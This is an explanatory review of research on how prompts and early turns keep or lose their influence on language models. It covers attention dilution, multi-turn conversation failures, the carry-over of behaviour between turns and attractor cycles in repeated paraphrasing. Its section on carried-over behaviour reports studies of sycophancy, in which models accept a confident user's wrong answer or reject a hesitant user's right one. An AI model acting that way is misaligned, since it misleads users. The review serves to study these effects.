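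Two unrelated prompts produced a larger offset than two that differed in one word, but both offsets faded at about the same rate. In the last measured layer of the smallest Pythia model, α was 0.70 for unrelated prompts and 0.69 for a one-word change. The offset between paraphrases faded more slowly, with an α of 0.59, which fits how slowly the effect of rewording faded in the poem experiment.

Xiang found that the offsets also faded in untrained networks with random weights, but more slowly, with α between about 0.2 and 0.5. Training therefore makes a model's state lose its dependence on the prompt faster, although the whole prompt remains in the trained model's input.

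### Why the offset shrinks

The main cause is that, at each position, attention divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens so far. If it divided the weight evenly, a 30-token prompt would get half of it after 30 further tokens and 3 per cent after 970. Xiang calls this dilution.

Information from the prompt can also reach later tokens indirectly, which Xiang calls relay. Tokens just after the prompt attend to it, so their internal states depend on it, and later tokens can pick up that dependence by attending to them. The model therefore computes different states for the same text when it follows two different prompts. Each layer after the first allows one more round of relay.

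Xiang proves that relay can slow the decay only a little in the very long run. For a model with L layers and a prompt of P tokens, the offset in the last layer is at most a constant times

P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t.

The division by t comes from dilution, and each round of relay adds one logarithmic factor. Since logarithms grow far more slowly than t, the offset approaches zero as t increases. The proof assumes, among other things, that attention scores stay within fixed limits, and it does not cover models in which some tokens can attend only to recent text.

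The bound is too loose to be useful at the lengths Xiang measured, because its constant is enormous. Trained models spread attention unevenly, so the proof has to allow for a prompt token getting far more weight than a later one. In the early layers of the trained 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the highest and lowest attention scores at a typical position differed by 17 to 18, and the exponential of 17 is about 24 million. For a 30-token prompt, the bound would become useful only after many hundreds of millions of tokens, but the measurements stop at about 2,000, Pythia's context limit. The theorem therefore doesn't predict the measured exponents of 0.55 to 0.7, but they don't contradict it either, even though they are below 1.

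An intervention gives more direct evidence for dilution. Xiang increased the attention scores of the prompt tokens as the text grew, just enough to offset the dilution that would occur if attention were spread evenly. In the smallest Pythia model, this reduced α from 0.56–0.98, depending on the layer, to 0.11–0.29.

Xiang tested a milder version on a small chat model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, telling it to answer only in French and having it write 2,048 tokens. Extra attention to the instruction raised the share of outputs entirely in French from 31 to 94 per cent. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, a constant increase in attention worked as well as one that grew with the text. The extra attention also made that model more likely to start writing about the instruction itself.

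### What survives when the model writes freely

In normal use, the model writes the text after the prompt, and that text can carry properties of the prompt forward even after the prompt's direct effect on the model has faded. Xiang tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B and Pythia-160m on three hand-written scenes. Each scene had four variants: one changed a detail (such as snow instead of rain in Paris), one paraphrased the opening, one rewrote it as a news report and one used another language.

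The models generated 32 continuations of each prompt at temperature 1. A simple classifier then predicted which of two prompts a continuation came from, using only the token counts in a recent stretch of 32 tokens for Qwen and 8 for Pythia. After 512 tokens, it could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in a detail, paraphrase or genre. It could still distinguish prompts in different languages, with an accuracy of 0.81 for Qwen and 0.84 for Pythia (chance is 0.5).

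The language survived because text in a language tends to produce more text in that language. A French prompt makes the first words likely to be French, and the model is then continuing a French text, so the next words are likely to be French even if the prompt no longer has much direct influence. A detail such as snow is not reinforced this way, because most sentences of a story do not mention the weather. The language did not leave a more lasting trace in the models' internal states. When the same text followed both prompts, the offset for language faded about as fast as the offset for a one-word change.

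Runs could also switch language. In Qwen, between 4 and 11 of the 32 runs per scene did so, mostly to Chinese, which the model is biased towards. Both languages were metastable, meaning that a run tended to stay in one but could still switch, and Chinese was harder to leave.

The evidence that language survives is much stronger than the evidence that the other properties disappear. Almost any French word identifies the language, but eight tokens from a story about a snowy day will rarely mention snow. The classifier also ignored word order and could not detect plot connections. A character who slipped on the ice early on might still be in hospital 500 tokens later, and a count of eight tokens would probably miss the link. With so few runs, chance alone could produce scores of about 0.6, so weak traces of genre or wording could have gone undetected.

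### Strong influence at a few positions

The offset can fade even though, as found earlier, the first token of a reasoning text can change its length hundreds of tokens later, because an average can be small while the influence at a few positions is large. If a change of prompt shifts a token's probability by 0.5 at one position in 50 and has no effect at the other 49, the average shift is 0.010, the same as for the simple rewording in the poem experiment. The first token's direct effect on the reasoning texts was similarly concentrated at a few positions.

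Xiang's method would largely miss such positions. It averages over 16 tokens, and it averages the offset over eight passages before measuring its size. If a prompt pushes the internal state one way in one passage and the opposite way in another, the effects cancel. When Xiang measured the offset's size in each passage before averaging, the decay in the deeper layers of the smallest Pythia model was slower, with α between 0.52 and 0.57 instead of between 0.58 and 0.67.

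The shared passages were also unrelated to the prompts, so they had few places where the prompt could matter. A prompt that asks for a letter ending with a joke, for example, may barely affect the middle of the letter but determine its last line. Measurements on an unrelated encyclopedia article would show the prompt's influence fading but miss its return at the end of the letter.

Small influences can also add up. If a prompt's effect on each token faded as t^(−0.6), the total over the first 10,000 tokens would be about seven times the total over the first 100. Xiang notes that the theorem does not rule out this kind of accumulation. In the two-style example, however, the total effect has a fixed limit.

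### From small models to current systems

It is unclear how far these rates of fading apply to current systems, which are far larger and have had extensive chat training. Size made little difference within the range Xiang tested. In the last measured layer, α was 0.66 in the smallest Pythia model, 0.58 in one about six times as large, and 0.58 and 0.55 in the two Qwen models. Dilution should occur in any model that divides a fixed amount of attention over a growing text, but training determines how much attention the prompt keeps. Even in these models, the fitted rate may not hold at greater lengths. Between about 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, the decay slowed in every layer of the smaller Qwen model, with α between 0.23 and 0.57.

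Chat training is the larger unknown, because it rewards a model for following its prompt to the end, and Xiang measured α only in base models. Marklová and colleagues repeated the poem experiment on another base model and three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In both base models and in Mistral-7B-Instruct, the effect of the rating prompt shrank towards the effect of a rewording. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a gap between the two effects remained. This might mean that chat training makes the type of request matter for longer, but 100 tokens of simple verse from three chat models are too little evidence to tell.

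The ban on colons shows that recent commercial models can follow an instruction through a list of dozens of ideas. But an instruction that applies to every line is easier to follow than one that applies only once, because each compliant line is also an example for the next.

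## Early mistakes and early feedback in conversation

In a conversation, the prefix contains the model's earlier replies as well as the user's messages. If the model answers before the user has explained everything, its guess stays in the prefix and can affect later replies, even after the user provides the missing details.

### A snowball problem in five messages

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave models the same tasks either all at once or piece by piece. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

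In the piece-by-piece version, the user first asks, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The user then mentions his sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting, revealing at most one detail per message. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and chooses which detail to reveal next. The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the user has nothing left to reveal, so the model can guess several times without penalty.

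A model given the rate and the target before the melting will probably answer three hours. When the user then mentions the melting, the model can start again and get five. It might instead patch its first answer by adding 1.2 hours to replace the 24 snowballs that melt in the first three. That gives 4.2 hours, which is wrong because snowballs keep melting during the extra time.

Laban and Hayashi prepared 600 instructions for six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, school maths, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents. They tested 15 models with ten runs per instruction at temperature 1, over 200,000 simulated conversations in total. As a control, they also gave each model all the pieces of an instruction at once, as a bulleted list.

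They summarise the result as a fall from about 90 per cent with whole instructions to 65 per cent in conversation. Their results table shows a larger fall on the four tasks marked right or wrong, where the 15 models averaged 84 per cent with whole instructions and 49 per cent piece by piece. Over all six tasks, the average relative loss was 39 per cent. The models did 95 per cent as well with the bulleted list as with the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

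The loss also depends on the task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when they received it whole. A new sentence rarely changes the translation of earlier ones, whereas the melting changes the whole answer to the snowball problem.

### Good runs and bad runs

Laban and Hayashi define two measures for comparing a model's ten runs of the same instruction. Aptitude, the 90th percentile of the scores, represents the good runs. Unreliability, the 90th percentile minus the 10th, is the gap between good and bad runs. Giving instructions piece by piece instead of whole lowered aptitude by 16 per cent on average and raised unreliability by 112 per cent, to an average of about 50 points.

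Laban and Hayashi conclude that models mainly become less reliable, not less able. For tasks marked right or wrong, however, their measures don't separate the two as clearly. Suppose a model's chance of solving each problem falls from 95 to 60 per cent. With ten runs per problem, its good runs still succeed, so its aptitude stays near 100, while its unreliability rises from about 12 to 96. Both scores would be the same whether an early guess caused the failures or chance decided every run at the last message.

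The temperature test gives better evidence that small early differences grow. When the models received the whole instruction at once, greedy decoding reduced unreliability to 7 points for GPT-4o-mini and 3 for GPT-4o. When they received it piece by piece over a conversation, unreliability remained at about 30 points for both, even when the simulated user also ran at temperature zero. Rounding can make greedy runs diverge, and in a conversation a changed reply can also change the user's next message.

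Even short conversations can make models less reliable. In a smaller test, Laban and Hayashi split each of 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. Unreliability rose sharply with only two pieces, and further splitting made little difference.

### How early guesses persist

Early guesses can affect the length of later answers, even when those answers are correct. In three of the four tasks where Laban and Hayashi measured length, the first attempt was about as long as an answer to the whole instruction, and each later attempt was longer. The models apparently added to their earlier attempts without removing assumptions that no longer applied. Correct programs were 27 per cent longer when they came from a piece-by-piece conversation, averaging 850 characters instead of 668.

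Conversations with early guesses also tended to score lower. On the programming and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because models may guess earlier on some problems than on others. A correct first attempt also ends the conversation, so if Laban and Hayashi counted only the turns that took place, it would always fall in the last fifth.

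In the summarising task, the first message itself had a lasting influence. The user added documents in each message, and the model wrote a new summary with citations each time. By the eighth message, models cited the first and latest documents most often. The latest documents received 20 per cent of the citations, while those from the second and third messages received 8 per cent each.

### Repeating the instructions

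Laban and Hayashi tested two remedies, Recap and Snowball, on the four tasks whose answers are graded right or wrong. In Recap, the user repeats every detail in one extra message at the end. In Snowball, the user repeats all the earlier details in each new message.

| How the user gives the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
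| Piece by piece | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Piece by piece, with a recap at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Piece by piece, with repeated reminders | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The recap recovered about half of the loss. The repeated reminders recovered 31 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 18 per cent for GPT-4o.

The recap result is some of the clearest evidence that earlier turns in a conversation can harm its outcome. The final message contains the same information as the list, and the model has already had several chances to answer, so the recap should score at least as high as the list if the earlier turns had no effect. It scored 18 points lower for GPT-4o-mini and 14 points lower for GPT-4o.

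### Is the user to blame?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the problem is a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them. The simulated user never objects to a wrong guess. If the model guesses three hours and the user replies only with another fact, the model may take this as approval. Liu and colleagues also consider early guessing reasonable, because training rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasive replies.

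Their remedy places a second language model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which the assistant then answers. The mediator follows a few rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. Under one rule, it takes facts only from the user and ignores the assistant's replies.

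| Model | Whole instruction | Piece by piece | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The scores are averages over the same four tasks. GPT-5.2, released after Laban and Hayashi's study, still lost almost half its score in conversation. Liu and colleagues also revealed the pieces in a logical order, so a confusing order cannot explain the drop.

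Rewriting the request helps, but the experiment does not show that misunderstood intent was the cause. Rewriting also removes the assistant's earlier guesses from its input, so Laban and Hayashi's explanation predicts an improvement too. Liu and colleagues argue that users leave out information that no model can recover, but the user has revealed everything by the last message, and a plain list of that information is enough for a high score. Liu and colleagues did not run the most direct test of their explanation, which would use a simulated user who objects to wrong guesses.

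*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) comes closer to separating the explanations. In the first of two experiments, three models worked on 48 of the piece-by-piece maths problems. Each problem had two versions with the same user messages, but the model saw its own earlier replies in only one of them. At each turn, the model could answer or say it needed more information.

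At the last message, GPT-4o-mini solved 33 problems with its earlier replies in the context and 43 without them. Mistral-7B solved 3 with its replies and 17 without them. Llama-4 Scout solved 41 and 46, a difference that was not statistically significant. The user's fragments were equally vague in both versions, and nobody rewrote them or objected to a mistake. On these problems, keeping the model's replies therefore caused much of the loss. Removing them also shortened the input, so their content may not be the only reason.

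Mistral-7B seems to have failed by repeating the pattern of its earlier replies. When those replies were in its context, it tended to respond to the last message by asking for more information again, even though it already had everything it needed.

### What to keep from a conversation

Laban and Hayashi advise users to abandon a conversation that has gone wrong and start a new one with the same information. They suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then pasting the result into the new conversation. The high scores for the bulleted list support this advice, although a summary written by the model could repeat its earlier mistakes.

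The evidence on summaries is mixed. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini an ordinary summary of the conversation, its average score rose only from 53.6 to 54.7. A memory system that stored and retrieved facts about the user raised it to 56.5. On database queries, the summary lowered the score from 52.5 to 44.9.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real conversations and replaced each of the assistant's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary, keeping the user's messages in full. GPT-5, acting as judge, often rated the next reply at least as highly as one based on the full history. Replies based on the summaries were also about 25 per cent shorter.

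One reason is that real users often change the subject or ask something new. Huang and colleagues found that 36.4 per cent of later messages made sense without the earlier turns. Deleting the whole history still made replies much worse. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue (2026)* similarly found that keeping the beginning and end of each assistant reply worked better than keeping everything or nothing, though its task was to spot contradictions between a user's requests.

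Huang and colleagues also give examples of details carried over by mistake. One user asked for code that used the UMAP method, then later asked for code that used t-SNE instead. The model copied a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code when the earlier reply was left out of its context. They report that stylistic quirks can spread in the same way, but they give only examples and do not measure how often this happens or how long it lasts.

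A summary is most useful when something other than the model guarantees its accuracy. In Şenol's second experiment, three models tracked budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory containers or project milestones over 100 turns. Each turn changed some quantities and included a question about them. The model received the full history in one version, and in the other only the latest message and an exact summary of the current state, computed by a separate program.

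With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60 per cent in the first five turns to about 10 per cent after turn 20. Over all 100 turns, it averaged 52 to 59 percentage points lower than with the summary. Harder questions alone do not explain the drop, because in conversations that stayed easy throughout, accuracy after turn 20 was 10 to 14 per cent with the full history and 82 to 86 per cent with the summary.

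Small errors can produce such a collapse if nothing corrects them. A model that had a 90 per cent chance of updating its record correctly at each turn, and no chance of repairing a mistake, would have a correct record at turn 20 only 12 per cent of the time. Şenol's experiment can't show that this happened, because the summary shortened the input, removed the old replies and kept the record for the model. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B were also much weaker than the strongest models available in November 2026.

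Şenol sampled several replies from GPT-4o-mini at the same point in each conversation and found that its mistakes were not mostly random. In the last 20 turns, only 8 per cent of its answers were correct, yet about 64 per cent of pairs of answers agreed. Sampling another reply from the same history would therefore often repeat the same error.

### Finding the turn that went wrong

Restarting a conversation discards useful information along with the mistake. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) introduces Loci, a method meant to remove only the mistake. It treats each exchange as a rule about what the user wants. If someone booking a flight says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m.", that rule excludes every flight the user would accept.

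When the user rejects a proposal, Loci considers the remaining possibilities. It gives each possibility x a probability b(x), based on how well it fits the recorded rules and how likely those rules are to be wrong. The probability that rule i is the mistake, or one of several, is

cᵢ = Σₓ b(x) × [1 − rᵢ(x)],

where rᵢ(x) is 1 if the rule allows x and 0 if it excludes it. Suppose the flights that only the first rule excludes have a total probability of 0.5, those that only the second excludes have 0.3, and those that both exclude have 0.2. The first rule then has a score of 0.7 and the second 0.5. The scores can add up to more than 1 because both rules may be wrong.

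Loci deletes rules with high scores, checks those with middling scores by asking the user, and keeps the rest. Morosini and colleagues tested it in games of twenty questions in which Llama 3.1 8B wrote the questions and interpreted the answers. After a wrong guess, Loci needed an average of 8.1 more interactions to find the right answer, compared with 20.2 when checking the rules from latest to earliest and 41.8 when restarting.

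The advantage over restarting was much smaller in dialogues about bookings and similar requests (2.6 interactions against 3.2), where the assistant could recover lost information with a few direct questions. These restarts also discarded everything except the rejected guess, whereas Laban and Hayashi advise users to carry their instructions over.

Llama was worse than Loci at finding Llama's mistakes. Morosini and colleagues found that recovery in the twenty-questions games took 41 per cent fewer interactions when they used Loci than when they asked Llama to rank the suspect turns. But Loci needs a complete list of possible goals and assumes that the user's goal stays the same. Neither condition usually holds when someone asks for help with an essay.

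### Refusals that follow refusals

A model's behaviour can also carry over between separate questions. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured this for refusals, false answers (which they call hallucinations) and sycophancy. In their test, a sycophantic model accepts a wrong answer from a confident user or rejects a right one from a hesitant user.

They treated each conversation as a two-state chain, like the earlier one for formal and casual sentences, with the behaviour either present or absent at each turn. They used 100 conversations per model and dataset to estimate the chance that each state would continue into the next turn. The trace is the sum of these two chances. It is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference and 2 if the state never changes.

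The mean trace over three open models and six datasets was 1.31. It was about 1.12 for false answers and reached 1.59 for refusals on Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that a model should decline. On that set, the models refused 89 per cent of the time after a refusal and 30 per cent of the time after an answer. The difference between these rates, 0.59, equals the trace minus 1.

In this chain, the effect of the first turn is 0.59 to the power t after t further turns. It falls to 0.35 after two turns, 0.07 after five and 0.005 after ten. After five turns, the chance of a refusal is 75 per cent if the conversation began with a refusal and 68 per cent if it began with an answer. Beginning with a refusal instead of an answer adds only about 1.4 later refusals, however long the conversation continues. For false answers, where the trace is 1.12, the effect is below 0.02 after two turns.

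These numbers show gradual forgetting rather than permanent lock-in, although Simhi and colleagues describe models as "geometrically trapped" by their history. Their evidence for a trap is that behaviours with a higher trace also had a wider angle between the model's average internal state with the behaviour and its average state without it. But when they shuffled the questions, the trace fell close to 1 while the angles stayed about the same, so a wide angle is not enough to keep a model in one state.

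The two-state chain may underestimate how long the influence lasts, because it uses only the previous turn. Simhi and colleagues found that behaviour two and three turns back also helped predict the next reply, though much less than the latest turn.

### Similar questions can look like persistence

The order of the questions may explain much of the high trace. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other to make the conversations coherent, so a model that refuses one question about weapons is likely to refuse the next one too, even if it ignores the first exchange.

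Suppose a model always refuses dangerous questions and always answers harmless ones, regardless of earlier turns. If each kind of question is followed by the same kind 80 per cent of the time, each state continues with probability 0.8 and the trace is 1.6. This is almost exactly the highest value in the study, even though no turn influences the next. The sequence of questions has the same role as the hidden bias in the coin example.

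Simhi and colleagues ran two relevant checks. In the first, they shuffled the questions. In the second, which used only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they looked at the same question after different behaviour in the previous turn. The table gives the trace in each case, and its last column is calculated from the two probabilities they report.

| Behaviour and dataset | Similar questions together | Shuffled questions | Same question (Llama only) |
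|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, NaturalQA | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| False answers, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, hesitant user who is right | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, confident user who is wrong | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

Shuffling removed about four fifths of the mean excess over 1. Simhi and colleagues take this to mean that models carry behaviour over mainly when a conversation stays on one topic. But shuffling would have the same effect if similar questions had produced the persistence, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

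The second check is more informative because the question stays the same. Simhi and colleagues call its results consistent with their main ones. All six values are above 1, but most are much closer to 1 than in the main results. On Do-Not-Answer, the excess over 1 is 0.05, compared with 0.59 in the main results. This difference could partly come from comparing one model with an average of three. If a trace of 1.17 reflects the true influence of the previous turn on refusals, the effect after two turns is only 0.03.

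The conversation history does change some answers, although this is a weaker finding than the persistence of one behaviour. The models used greedy decoding, yet for 9 to 33 per cent of the questions repeated across conversations, depending on the dataset, Llama showed the behaviour in some conversations but not in others. Rounding may account for a few of these cases.

Two commercial models had comparable or lower traces when similar questions were grouped. GPT-5 ranged from 1.02 to 1.23 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.99 to 1.40. Simhi and colleagues excluded refusals from these tests because the companies' filters can block a request before the model answers.

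The study could also have varied the first turn directly but did not. Simhi and colleagues began every conversation with an example exchange they supplied, and in the refusal datasets the assistant always refused in that exchange. Starting half the conversations with a helpful answer to the same question would have shown how long the effect of the first refusal lasted.

### Early praise, criticism and correction

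Few experiments seem to have changed only the first round of feedback and then measured the style of later replies. In such an experiment, researchers would praise the model's first reply in some runs and criticise the same reply in others, then send identical neutral messages in every run. Existing studies partly address how early feedback affects later style.

*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) offers the closest evidence on early feedback, because it followed a model's emotional tone over several turns. Repeated negative feedback made the model's replies increasingly frustrated. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with a placeholder but kept the criticism, frustration rose much less. Putting the whole history into a single user message made little difference, so the effect depended more on the conversation's content than on its format.

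Criticism thus seems to affect tone partly through the model's own words, which is also how early guesses have their effect in maths problems. An apology or a complaint stays in the prefix and gives the model a tone to continue. But the model was criticised at every turn, so the experiment cannot show whether one harsh message at the start would have a lasting effect.

Other studies of tone measured different outcomes. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) varied the politeness of single multiple-choice questions and measured performance, which differed between models. In *How Human is AI?* (2026), participants praised ChatGPT, blamed it or expressed anger while working on tasks with it. The study tested whether the emotion changed ChatGPT's output or the tone of emails the participants wrote to a co-worker.

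*Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) looked at how style carries over without praise or criticism. The study gave models the first five turns of a human dialogue and compared the model's first contribution with each of those turns. On most measures of style, models followed a pattern over time similar to people's. For proper nouns, their overlap with the latest turn was much higher than people's, which suggests that recent wording influences models especially strongly.

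In real conversations, the effects of early feedback can also last because the user's behavior changes. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) models a conversation in which the user's next message depends on the model's earlier replies, so a bad first experience can affect everything that follows. Someone who has just corrected a mistake may write longer instructions or ask simpler questions. The later replies would then differ even if the model had no tendency to continue in the same tone.

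Ordinary chat logs are a poor substitute for an experiment on early feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that praise is rare in two large collections of conversations and that criticism is frequent in later turns. Logs therefore contain few conversations that open with praise. Conversations with early criticism probably also began with a worse reply or a harder request, either of which could change the style of the rest of the conversation.

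## Models that rewrite their own text again and again

In a rewriting loop, a model rewrites a text and then receives only the result as its next input, whereas in a conversation its early replies stay in the prefix. The original text can therefore affect the twentieth version only through the nineteen versions in between. Such loops show how a model's own preferences change a text when they are applied many times.

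### Paraphrases that alternate between two versions

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase their own output for 15 rounds, starting from 1,000 English sentences. The models tended to end up alternating between two versions of a sentence, rather than drifting further from the original each round.

One of the original texts was about the filibuster in the US Senate. In round 7, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" against a majority "dominating the minority". In round 8, it wrote that the filibuster "acts as a protection" against a majority "overpowering the minority". In round 9, it repeated its round 7 wording with one word added.

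To measure this, Wang and colleagues used edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If Tᵢ is the version after round i and d is the edit distance, their score is

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂).

A τ of 1 means that every version matches the one from two rounds earlier. On the English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so the evidence for alternation comes from comparing every pair of versions. Versions from even rounds resembled one another, as did those from odd rounds, but the two groups differed.

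### Why the loop repeats so soon

A loop that always gives the same output for the same input must eventually repeat, just as an endless greedy run must, but that could take a long time. If a sentence had a million acceptable paraphrases and each led to another one picked arbitrarily, the loop would pass through about 1,250 of them on average before its first repeat.

Wang and colleagues attribute the short cycles to self-reinforcement, in which models favour certain forms of text and amplify them from round to round. They measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. With each round, the new paraphrase became easier to predict from the version before it, until the perplexity levelled off. They also measured how predictable the previous version would be as a paraphrase of the current one. At first it was very unpredictable, but within a few rounds it was about as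 predictable as the next version. By then, consecutive versions were likely paraphrases of each other.

The paraphrasing model receives only the latest version of the text, so a phrase survives only if that version contains it or a synonym that the model tends to turn back into it. This differs from reinforcement in the Pólya urn, which keeps every ball added to it.

The instruction helps explain why the cycle has two versions. A paraphrase has to differ from its input, so the model cannot return the same text, but it can return the version before that. When Wang and colleagues showed the model the last two versions and required something different from both, it settled into cycles of three.

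Cycles also appeared in other tasks that a model can reverse. For paragraphs, τ was 0.80 for paraphrasing, 0.86 for polishing, 0.87 for translating back and forth, and 0.65 for switching between informal and formal style.

### Changing the temperature, the prompt or the model

Higher temperatures made the versions differ more, but the alternation continued until the text turned into nonsense. It also persisted when Wang and colleagues picked one of four prompts at random in each round, or alternated between four models. The texts became increasingly predictable to Llama-3-8B even when other models had written them, so the models seem to share some preferences.

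Prompting the model for more varied grammar lowered τ from 0.80 to 0.67. Versions two rounds apart then had an average edit distance of 0.33, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase. In another test, the researchers edited 5 per cent of the text after each round. Replacing words with synonyms barely weakened the cycle (τ fell from 0.77 to 0.73), while swapping words around lowered τ to 0.62.

The researchers made cycles more likely by keeping the most probable of the ten candidates the model produced in each round. This removes much of the randomness that a higher temperature adds. The cycles weakened when a candidate was picked at random instead.

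In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) took the first sentence of 450 documents and had four models rephrase each one 50 times. They kept every rewrite and used it as the next input. With greedy decoding, most loops soon reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle. Given "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start", while Llama-3.1-8B alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue".

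Random sampling produced many more distinct sentences. Geng and colleagues extended the sampled loops of GPT-4o-mini to 500 rewrites, at temperature 0.7.

| Source of the first sentence | Distinct sentences in 50 rewrites | Distinct sentences in 500 rewrites | Loops with a new sentence in the last 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film scripts | 24 | 104 | 67% |
| Literature | 24 | 106 | 66% |
| News | 31 | 163 | 76% |

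These loops kept returning to about ten sentences but also kept producing new ones. Geng and colleagues used the first half of each loop to estimate how often each sentence would appear in the long run. These estimates predicted the sentence frequencies in the second half less well than the first-half frequencies did. Even 500 rewrites were therefore too few for the loops to reach their long-run behaviour.

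Geng and colleagues' results differ from Wang and colleagues' partly because the two studies count repeats differently. Geng and colleagues count a sentence as new even if only a comma has changed. Wang and colleagues use edit distance, by which that sentence is almost identical to the old one. They can therefore detect a loop that alternates between two groups of similar sentences without repeating any sentence exactly.

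When GPT-4o-mini rewrote paragraphs 50 times, it rarely reproduced an earlier paragraph exactly, but it often repeated individual sentences. It wrote 20 to 27 distinct versions of each original sentence, about as many as when it rewrote single sentences. A paragraph repeats only if all its sentences repeat at once. If each of five sentences independently had a 50 per cent chance of matching an earlier version, the whole paragraph would match only about 3 per cent of the time.

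Replacing one fixed prompt with another had much less effect than switching from greedy decoding to sampling. Alternating between prompts produced more distinct sentences than using one throughout, but some still recurred. Sentences also recurred when GPT-4o-mini took turns with a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

### A test from the telephone game

A loop can settle down and still depend on its original text. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, introduced a simple way to estimate how much. They passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 model calls, with five runs for each combination of text, model and instruction. They measured each text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and fitted a straight line for each property:

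final value = I + s × initial value.

The slope s is the share of an initial difference that remains at the end. If each further chain of the same length would have the same effect, one can apply the formula repeatedly to its own result. When s lies between −1 and 1, the values approach I/(1 − s), the one number the formula leaves unchanged. Perez and colleagues call this number the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength.

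Suppose the slope s is 0.5 and the intercept I is 0.2. The limit is then 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A text that starts at 1 moves to 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475, and one that starts at 0 moves to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35. The gap between them halves at each step, from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. In Perez and colleagues' experiment, each step is a whole chain of 50 rewrites. If the gap shrank at a constant rate within a chain, a slope of 0.5 would mean that each rewrite removed only about 1.4 per cent of the remaining gap.

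Perez and colleagues found an attractor in this sense for every property, model and instruction. However, a straight line with a slope other than 1 leaves exactly one value unchanged, so the test cannot detect more than one stable style. For example, suppose the starting texts' positivity is spread evenly from −1 to 1, and all the negative texts end at −0.5 and all the positive ones at 0.5. The best-fitting line then has a slope of 0.75 and an intercept of zero, so the test gives a single attractor at 0, where no chain ends. This matters in practice because the final positivity scores of both Llama 3 models formed two separate peaks.

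The test also assumes that the next 50 rewrites would act like the first 50. In the example with s = 0.5, the text that started at 1 might have reached 0.7 after ten rewrites, and the one that started at 0 might have reached 0.2, with neither changing after that. The fitted line would be the same, but the gap would never close. Running the chains for 100 rewrites and fitting the final values against those at rewrite 50 would test this. A slope near 1 would mean that the remaining differences were lasting, and a slope near 0.5 that they were still shrinking. Perez and colleagues did a related check by estimating the attractors from the first ten rewrites and comparing them with the results after 50, which they judged by eye to be a good match.

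### Forgetting the original or settling near it

Two different processes can therefore look like convergence. Texts may all end up in the same style, whatever the originals were like. Alternatively, each text may stop changing or enter a cycle, with a result that still depends on its original. Wang and colleagues' paraphrases mostly followed the second pattern. Repeatedly paraphrasing a sentence about the filibuster led to a cycle between two sentences about the filibuster, and a different original would have led to a different pair.

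Intermediate cases are possible too. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, cite an experiment in which one AI system described an image, another drew a new image from the description, and so on. The 700 runs ended in 12 kinds of image. The starting point may affect which of the 12 a run reaches, but it can have little other lasting effect.

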